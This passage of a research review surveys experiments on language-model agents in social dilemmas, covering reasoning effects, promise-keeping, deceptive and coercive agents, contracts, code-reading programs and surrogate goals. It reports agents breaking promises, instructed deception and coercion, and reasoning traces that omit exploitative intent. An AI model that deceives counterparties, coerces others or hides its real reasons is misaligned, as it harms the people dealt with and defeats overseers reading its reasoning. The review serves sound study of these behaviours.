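They also paired players that saw 2 rounds of history with players that saw 80. The player with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout. Both players were in the same game, so a bad run of events alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

Training could reverse the effect. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from a public goods game. After this training, its cooperation with an 80-round record rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. The researchers selected the examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever happens. Games against copies of itself can't rule this out. An opponent that always defects would be a better test.

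### Whether reasoning reduces cooperation

According to Liu and colleagues' review of earlier work, two papers from 2025 found that models which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering can cooperate less than models that answer directly. The papers are Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models* and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by reasoning*. *Corrupted by reasoning* reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

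In a public goods game, players choose whether to contribute to a common pool, which grows and is then divided equally. In one version that Huynh and colleagues used, each of three players can contribute 10 points and the pool doubles. Each contribution returns 6.67 points to every player, so the group gains 10 points while the contributor loses 3.33. If the game is played once, a selfish player does best by keeping the points. A selfish player also does best by defecting in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, so lower cooperation in these games may reflect a correct analysis of the payoffs. Reasoning may not be necessary for this, since some newer models defect in single-round games without it.

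A fall in cooperation is more worrying in repeated games, where a selfish player often has good reason to cooperate. Liu and colleagues tested the same models with and without written reasoning. Given an 80-round record in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. This is an extreme case, because the researchers reported the game in which each model struggled most. Still, removing the reasoning generally reduced the harm from a long record.

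Newer reasoning models don't show a general decline in cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models in 20-round games against scripted partners, half of which played an extortion strategy and half a generous one. The cooperation rate was 56.8% for Claude 3.5 and 56.7% for the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4.6, while among OpenAI's models it rose from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 54.4% for GPT-5.2.

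The newer models were selective about when they cooperated, which these averages don't show. Together with Gemini 3, they cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and only 18% with extortionate ones. In a game where cooperating always gives a player a higher payoff than defecting, the newer models always cooperated. The older models did so only about 60% of the time, apparently because they tried to match their partner's behaviour.

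It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from reasoning. The two generations also differed in size and training, and in the main experiment de Melo and colleagues asked only the newer models to explain every move. When they reduced how long the newer models could reason, those models still did better than the older ones in the game where cooperating is always the better choice, so part of the improvement probably came from training.

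Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, ran 250 games between a small open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and five fixed strategies. They interrupted the model at each step of its reasoning and measured its current guess about which opponent it was facing and which move it was leaning towards. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the best move.

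| Opponent | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 34% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning made the model more likely to defect in general. It appears to have helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat because defection happened to be the best move against the first three opponents, and against grim trigger once the model had defected. Cooperation was the best move against tit-for-tat because the prompt gave the game a 70% chance of continuing after each round, just above the two-thirds that cooperation requires.

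The model often failed to recognise tit-for-tat. After several rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks the same as an opponent that always defects, and the model could tell them apart only by cooperating. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model misidentified its opponent, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. Larger models may handle this better, and an opponent that can adapt might offer to restart cooperation.

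The written reasoning was also incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that estimates which words a model's inner layers are preparing it to produce. In about 74% of rounds, the method detected words related to exploitation that never appeared in the text. An agent's written reasoning may therefore not fully explain why it defected.

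## Experiments with promises, reputations, contracts and readable programs

In the experiments described so far, agents mostly had to judge each other by their moves. Deployed agents could also exchange promises, consult records of past behaviour, sign contracts or publish the code that determines their choices. Of these, a promise that can be broken without penalty constrains an agent least.

### Promises that models didn't choose

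Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models would stick to announced moves in six single-round games, mostly in groups of three to five. One was the diner's dilemma, in which people split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. The expensive dish gives whoever orders it 5 more points of enjoyment but adds 6 points to the bill. With five diners, that person pays 1.2 of the 6 points and gains 3.8 overall, while the other four lose 4.8 between them. Each diner gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one.

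Each prompt listed the moves that the model and the other players had announced, and the model then chose its real move. On average, the real move differed from the announced one in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers sorted these deviations into four classes by the effect each would have if everyone else kept their word.

| Class | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | Example | Share of opportunities taken |
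|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | Three people may catch nine fish in total before the lake collapses. The others announce 3 each, and the model announces 2 but catches 3. | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | The model announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one. | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Better off | The model announces the expensive dish and orders the cheap one. | 27.7% |
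| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | No better off | The model announces 2 fish and catches 4, so the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. | 19.3% |

On average, models took harmless opportunities to gain about twice as often as harmful ones, but individual models differed widely. In a public goods game, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3 235B contributed less than they had announced essentially every time they announced a contribution above zero. The smaller Qwen3 30B always contributed what it had announced.

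The main limit of this experiment is that the models didn't make the promises themselves; the researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations. A player that ignored its announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two possible moves, and five times in six in the three games with six. That averages 66.7%, exactly GPT-5 Mini's rate, and seven of the other eight models had rates between 54% and 68%. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence that models go back on their word, and mainly shows that most of them gave little weight to a sentence saying they had promised something.

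Some broken announcements may also have been mistakes. In the El Farol bar problem with three or four players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced every time, and half of those switches left it worse off.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, most of the reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. They conclude that the models were pursuing points without reflection, more than deliberately deceiving anyone. But a model has little reason to discuss a promise it never made, especially when the prompt asks only for brief reasoning.

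### Promises that models made themselves

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move, saw the other announcements and then chose its move. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

The agents also broke their own promises, but how often depended on the game. When all five agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises in the diner's dilemma and 15.3% in the weakest-link game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude kept every promise in the weakest-link game but broke 61.9% in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must accept a loss or everyone suffers. An agent's honesty in one kind of deal is therefore a poor predictor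 of its honesty in another.

Most of the broken promises looked planned. In the conditions with the most broken promises, the agent's private plan had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. The planning prompt may have encouraged this, because the agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say.

Some broken promises hurt no one. In the diner's dilemma, five Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points, almost the maximum the group could get. Five GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many by announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one, and got 2 points each.

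Agents could also become more honest without cooperating more. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the diner's dilemma together, both began by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they truthfully said they would order the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they still got only 2 points a round.

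Llama did badly in mixed groups. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments and the others treated them as cheap talk. This can't be the whole explanation, because among its own copies Llama ordered the cheap dish even when the others had announced the expensive one. The payoffs imply that it ordered the cheap dish in almost every round with its copies and in about half the rounds with Claude, so it did adjust to its partners, but not enough to avoid being exploited. An owner who tests an agent only against copies of itself would miss this weakness.

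### When messages help

Other experiments have found that messages greatly increase cooperation. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four open-weight models play a stag hunt. The models never cooperated without communication, but cooperation rose to 96.7% when each could first send one word. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern.

This is consistent with frequent promise-breaking, because keeping a promise to cooperate gives an agent a higher payoff than breaking it in a stag hunt when the others keep theirs, but not in a single-round prisoner's dilemma or diner's dilemma.

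Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game in which players could spend tokens to punish one another. When the common pool grew by a factor of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Larger contributions alone would have raised payoffs, so the loss must have come from punishment, which takes tokens from both sides. When the pool grew by a factor of 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 458 to 480. But this version isn't a social dilemma, because with four players and a factor of 4, each contributor gets back exactly what it put in.

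Messages can also help in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation may already be worthwhile but mistakes can destroy it. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, play 30 rounds in which each chosen move had a 10% chance of being reversed. After choosing a move, each agent could send one sentence, which the other saw before the next round. The researchers instructed some agents only to maximise their payoff, some not to deceive or exploit anyone, and some to mislead their opponent for their own benefit.

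The payoff-maximising agents used messages to explain accidental defections and suggest a fresh start. Their chance of cooperating again after mutual defection rose from 9% without messages to 22% with them. They broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate, while the deceptive agents broke 84%. The deceptive agents gained little from this because their opponents stopped cooperating with them.

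Deception benefited an agent much more in a game with four players. Each agent could harvest apples for itself or clean up pollution that reduced the harvest for everyone. Allowing messages raised the earnings of a deceptive agent among three honest ones from 3.76 to 7.13 apples a round and lowered each honest agent's earnings from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent claimed to be cleaning in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. A victim in the prisoner's dilemma can retaliate against the agent that lied to it, but the honest agents in this game could retaliate only by letting the pollution build up, which would have hurt them as well.

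Reading an agent's reasoning may not expose such lies. The text of the deceptive agents' private reasoning did not show whether they would keep a promise to cooperate. A classifier using the model's internal activations separated kept promises from broken ones perfectly. However, the agent had meant to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 cases, so this result needs a larger test.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

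*CoopEval* tested arrangements that can make cooperation the better choice even for a selfish player. Tewolde and colleagues left out cheap talk because it leaves defection dominant in a single-round dilemma. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with written reasoning and one without. The models made more than 50,000 decisions, and each prompt told the model to maximise its own points.

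Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three games. In a public goods game, three players could contribute to a pool that grew by half. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from $2 to $5, and the cheaper seller earned $4 more than the other. Each seller wants to charge slightly less than its rival, which drives both down to $2. In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

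Tewolde and colleagues added one of these arrangements to each game:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see what their new partners did recently. In a fuller version, they also see the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** A player can let a mediator choose its move. Everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance, for example "cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone".
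- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their moves.

With that mediator, delegating in the prisoner's dilemma is never worse than defecting. If the other player also delegates, both get 2 points instead of 1. If the other player defects, the mediator defects too.

A contract can make cooperation strictly dominant. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 3 points and its victim gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay its victim 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

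The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and the group played under the winning proposal. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
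|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partners' records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The newer models almost always defected when there was no arrangement. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, which is one reason the average is slightly above zero.

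Contracts had their largest advantage over repetition in the public goods game. A player who stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong, whereas a contract can penalize only the free-rider.

A group also needed only one player who could design a good contract. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the others did. Players then accepted most of the winning contracts. Mediators scored lower on average, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to them. Sometimes GPT-4o recognised that delegating was the best move but chose its move at random to "stay unpredictable".

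Contracts move points between players, so the averages don't show who benefited. One model can earn more than it would from full cooperation while another loses. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the scale and Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude's average payoff was lower than if everyone had defected, so its owner might have preferred no contract. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

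### Why theory rates the arrangements equal

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four arrangements can sustain full cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this requires that the game be likely enough to continue. The proofs all use versions of grim trigger. Under mediation, for example, the players delegate to the mediator if the group chose a suitable one and defect otherwise.

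The arrangements are therefore equal only in the outcomes they make possible. Defection by everyone also remains an equilibrium under each of them, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium real players will reach. Once a well-designed contract is in force, a player can see that cooperating is the better choice without predicting what anyone else will do. Under repetition and reputation, a player has to guess how others will respond in later rounds.

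The theorem also doesn't cover repetition and reputation as tested, because the proof requires complete histories and the models saw only the last three rounds. For reputation, the proof also requires the fuller records. For limited histories, Tewolde and colleagues proved only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium if the history is long enough. This result is weaker because a Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that players wouldn't want to carry out.

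### Why reputation did poorly

A record of past moves is hard to interpret because a partner that defected may have been exploiting someone or punishing a cheat. In the theory, a player therefore counts as bad only if it defected against a good partner. Applying that rule requires knowing who the earlier partners were and how they had behaved. The models cooperated less when they had fuller records, even though these should have helped them apply the rule.

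Their behaviour also gave partners little reason to build a good reputation. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Geminis defected between 50% and 100% of the time. Those defections went into the records and gave later partners a reason to defect too, so a few defectors can affect everyone when players keep changing partners.

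The models could make some use of partners' records. In a stag hunt, where a player only has to work out whether others will cooperate, average payoffs rose from 3.67 without any arrangement to 4.96 with the records, out of a maximum of 5. The records seem to have helped the models predict what partners would do, but failed as a way to reward and punish them. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test systems that use a shared rule to label each player good or bad, which might have worked better.

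The researchers also found that reputation worked better when the chance of another round was lower, the opposite of what theory predicts.

### When better-scoring models spread

The averages above come from a population with equal shares of all six models. Owners would probably drop agents that earned little, so Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics to simulate what would happen if better-scoring models spread. With no arrangement, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because GPT-4o, which occasionally cooperated, was easy to exploit and died out. With repetition, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators or contracts it reached almost exactly 1.

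Selection helped because the arrangements changed which behaviour earned the most. Models that refused good contracts or defected against partners who would retaliate lost ground to models that cooperated with one another. Some early success also depended on weak opponents. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen's payoff fell from second-highest to second-lowest as the population changed.

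The result for repetition is especially encouraging because repetition needs no outside authority. However, the simulation only changed the shares of six fixed models. The models couldn't learn, and no one could introduce an agent built to exploit the others. The payoffs also came from only three runs of each match-up. The researchers couldn't run the same simulation for reputation, because a player's payoff there depends on the whole mix of partners and their histories and can't be read from a table of separate match-ups.

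### Who would enforce a contract

In *CoopEval*, the experiment's software transferred the points, so a player that had accepted a contract couldn't refuse to hand them over. Contracts between deployed agents would need someone to enforce them.

A court could hold the owners responsible if they had authorised their agents to sign. But agents may make many deals that are too small to be worth suing over. For these, a marketplace could hold a deposit from each side. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the deposit would have to cover a payment of more than 1 point, the amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator.

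An enforcer can only act on what it can observe, and it may have interests of its own. For example, a marketplace that earns most of its fees from large sellers has a reason to favour them in disputes. Some outcomes also have no fair substitute in money. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item its owner is emotionally attached to.

According to Tewolde and colleagues, the economists Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that letting each player commit to payments separately does not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Later designs, including the one in *CoopEval*, therefore require players to accept a contract before it takes effect.

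Easy enforcement would also help agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Two sellers could sign a contract that fines whichever one lowers its price first. A court would normally refuse to enforce it, but a program holding deposits from both sellers might collect the fine automatically.

### Programs that read each other's code

A program that both sides can read carries out its owner's commitment itself, so no one has to enforce the commitment with fines. In theory, programs that read each other's code can cooperate even in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could understand and write such programs.

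The researchers first gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with random characters. This accuracy suggests that language models could predict roughly what an opponent's code will do, as Lin and colleagues propose, at least for short programs. But the test is easier than real bargaining, because a program that cooperates with a constant cooperator may still exploit an opponent that behaves differently.

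In the second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. Each program played ten rounds and received the opponent's code as input. Both players then saw the results and each other's programs, and wrote new ones. They did this ten times. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped.

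The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used much misleading code, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and lost only moderate amounts to the others.

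The first set of programs used the opponent's code most often, and later sets used it far less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat based only on past moves. They still adapted to one another between games. A GPT-4o judge found that more than 90% of the programs written after the first set reacted to the opponent's previous program.

Each game lasts ten rounds, which makes the experiment a weak test of program equilibrium. A program can learn about its opponent from the opponent's past moves, and reciprocity can support cooperation without any code-reading. A single-round game would show whether models can use readable code to reach cooperation that is impossible without it.

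Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used replicator dynamics to see which of the three kinds of agent would spread. In the Coin Game, the agents that maximised their payoff took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Readable code didn't guarantee a good outcome, which is consistent with the theory that both cooperation and defection can be equilibria.

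In these games, the code each program received was guaranteed to be the code its opponent would run. Outside the games, companies would have to prove this to each other. The researchers also didn't use formal proofs to check what the programs would do.

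## Experiments with threats and first strikes

An agent that defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma has to face the same partner in the next round, but a surprise attack or a ruinous lawsuit may end the interaction.

### Attack or wait

Chupilkin tested language models in a security dilemma. In each period, every agent chooses to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking an agent that does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. The prisoner's dilemma has the same ranking.

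In the basic version, two copies of a model played for up to ten periods but were told only that the number was unknown. Chupilkin then changed one thing at a time by adding a third agent, announcing that there would be exactly ten periods, or opening a public channel for messages. Four models each played all four versions 20 times, for 320 games in total. The table shows how many games ended in an attack.

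| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

One attacker is enough to start a war, so adding a third agent would raise the rate of war even if no agent became more aggressive. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49% in the basic game to 62% with three agents.

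The content of the messages can explain very little of the drop from 65% to 42.5%. Agents could read one another's messages only from the following period, and 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first. The prospect of communicating, or just the different prompt, must have changed the agents' opening moves. War was rare after a peaceful first period, breaking out in one of the remaining 47 games with messages and one of the remaining 29 without.

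Some agents used the channel to propose rules. One GPT-5 agent suggested that each side announce any attack one period in advance, so that both would attack together and neither could gain from surprise. Either side could still break the rule, because messages were not binding.

### When an attack can't be punished

An attack ends the game, so the victim can never punish it. This could make peace harder to sustain here than cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, depending on whether payoffs add up across periods, which the prompt does not specify.

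Suppose an attack ends the game for both players, and the payoffs are the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0. Attacking a peaceful partner then earns 5 in total, while lasting peace earns 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Peace earns at least as much when δ is 0.4 or more. The threshold under grim trigger is 0.5, because a defector still collects 1 point in every later round. Ending the game is therefore a harsher penalty than grim trigger, so peace should be easier to sustain.

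If only the final outcome counts, an attacker gives up nothing by ending the game, and attacking at once is never worse than waiting. The game is then in effect a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

The models' private reasoning suggests that they read the prompt differently. Sonnet weighed "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" against a single best one, which makes sense only if payoffs accumulate over rounds. GPT-5 argued that attacking was sure to avoid the worst payoff, which is how a player would reason about a single round. Part of the gap between Sonnet's 0% and GPT-5's 95% may therefore come from an ambiguous prompt rather than from how peaceful each model is.

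The ambiguity also matters when the agents know which period is the last. Several agents explained their attacks by backward induction, and Gemini concluded that attacking from the start was the only subgame perfect strategy. This is correct with the standard payoffs. Both agents will attack in period ten, so waiting in period nine earns at most 3 + 1 = 4 points, while a surprise attack earns 5. But if a surprise attack earned only 3.5, two agents could rationally keep the peace until the last period. The ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases, so if payoffs add up across periods, the ranking alone doesn't imply an early attack.

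A war rate also can't be compared directly with a cooperation rate. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Each of those games would count as a war under Chupilkin's measure. Even so, the agents in Chupilkin's experiment turned hostile much sooner. With a known end, 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period and only one in the last. One reason may be that retaliation was impossible there, but the prompts also differed. Pal and colleagues' prompt listed points and used neutral labels for the moves, while Chupilkin's used the word "attack".

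### Dilemmas told as stories

Few real decisions come with a ranking of outcomes. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

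Fifteen models each played both sides of every story. The table shows how often some of them chose the moves that gave the two players the highest combined payoff.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 38% | 44% |
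| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Self-interest could explain why DeepSeek's results differed between the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, since of the two games, only chicken gives a selfish player a reason to yield. Gemini 3 Flash's results are also consistent with self-interest, because it cooperated mainly in games where cooperating can benefit the player. GPT-5.2's results are harder to explain, because it cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt.

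A high score isn't always good for an agent's owner. The minister in the story, for example, would not want to accept limits while the rival accelerates. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models instead of each with itself, scores fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

Models also did worse when the text looked more like game theory. Adding payoff numbers to the stories lowered the share of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by 10.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and three other models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. In *CoopEval*, the models also almost always defected in single-round games.

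Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs make models reason more selfishly. Alternatively, models may cooperate more in the stories because these describe harm to outsiders, such as people killed by a malfunctioning weapon, which the two players' payoffs leave out. If a model takes that harm into account, the story isn't a true prisoner's dilemma for it. Under either explanation, an experiment with bare payoffs may underestimate how cooperative a model would be in a realistic setting. Giving an agent a points target could also make it less cooperative than its owner intended.

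### Who yields in chicken

Closely related models can play the game of chicken in opposite ways. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play single rounds against one another, 300 for each pairing. IBM's Granite 4.1 model with 8 billion parameters drove straight in 96% of its rounds, while the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters always swerved.

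The two Granite models that always swerved came first, averaging about 87 on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best. The 8-billion-parameter version came last with 69.6. Nearly every round it played ended in either a win worth 100 or a crash worth 0, so its opponents must have swerved about 70% of the time. To beat the top average by always driving straight, a model would have needed opponents that swerved more than 87% of the time. The models saw no record of earlier rounds, so none could make others swerve by building a reputation for driving straight.

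Mammadli and colleagues calculated that researchers need about 150 runs per pairing to detect all the real differences between models that these games can reveal. Chupilkin's 20 runs are enough to distinguish Sonnet from GPT-5 in the basic game, but not to show that messages affected GPT-5, whose war rate fell from 95% to 90%, a difference of one game.

Promises can be dangerous in chicken, because a driver who believes that the other will swerve does best by going straight. Cobben and colleagues tested this by adding descriptions of messages or contracts to the prompts of six models. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, as models told that the other side would swerve often went straight. The contracts were only text in a prompt, and either player could ignore them. A contract that forced both sides to swerve would have prevented every crash. Contracts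 still raised the share of best outcomes by 3 points on average across all six games, so the harm in chicken isn't visible in the average.

### Teaching an agent a surrogate goal

Owners could also try to make failed threats harmless by giving their agents a surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can adopt one by treating a threat to burn money exactly like an equally expensive threat to harm their user.

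The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend a certain sum on spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same sum. The model decides whether the owner should give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to estimate the probability of each choice.

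In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats at the same rate as real ones. One pointless threat was to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers therefore added long instructions with examples of when to give in, so the results provide little evidence about how models respond to threats without such guidance.

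They compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer the ordinary threats.
- A three-step procedure first asks the model whether a text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second prompt has the model rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten text.
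- The fourth method is the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning came closest to making models respond the same way to both kinds of threat. The three-step procedure was a close second, and prompting did much worse. The order was the same for every model on which the researchers compared the methods. In the three-step procedure, the model that makes the final decision never sees the surrogate threat. This helps because a model that knew that only money would burn might be less willing to give in.

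The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where someone might burn money without making a threat, such as an art installation that burns banknotes. An agent with a surrogate goal should behave normally in these cases.

| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Approximate change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Closest | 9 points |
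| Three steps | Close | 1 to 5 points |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | Just over 5 points |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Much worse | More than 10 points |

The three-step procedure and fine-tuning left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while prompting altered them. Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more questions. In the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

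The models are old for a paper published in April 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the models they prompted included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models may follow complicated prompts better, which could reduce the advantage of the other methods.

A larger gap is that no agent in the experiment chose which threat to make. When both threats are equally easy to make and work equally well, a threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. But a threatener who doesn't know about the surrogate goal might then carry out a harmful threat because the agent is less likely to give in.

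Real disputes also allow more than two responses. A business could answer a threat of negative advertising with a positive campaign of its own, but a threat to burn money has no obvious equivalent response. The researchers would then have trouble deciding what the agent should do, let alone training it to do so.

### Agents that make threats

Researchers have very little evidence on whether AI agents threaten one another when nobody tells them to. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, know of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents. According to them, Karbing and colleagues (2026) study how language-model agents reason about threats and offers, but not how effectively the agents use them.

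Smith and colleagues instructed their agents to coerce others. In one test, two agents arranged a meeting for their users, and one had tools to penalize the other. It got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it was instructed to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the attempts ended with no meeting, usually when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Targets that refused to give in tended to offer a compromise, which the coercive agent rejected. These conversations had a shorter limit, which may have increased the number of failures. Agents instructed to deceive did better, getting their preferred time in 69.7% of runs and failing to reach a deal in only 13.4%.

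Some models rarely made threats even when told to coerce. Across all of Smith and colleagues' coercion tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in only 17 of 2,221 runs, and each time the threat involved a negative review or report about the other agent.

These tests measure how well agents can coerce, not how often they would choose to. To measure that, researchers would have to count threats in negotiations where the instructions don't mention threats. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) includes a definition of a threat that researchers could use for this count. In its example, an agent threatens that unless its partner leaves it a shared resource, it will take all of the resource, which would cancel the deal for both sides.

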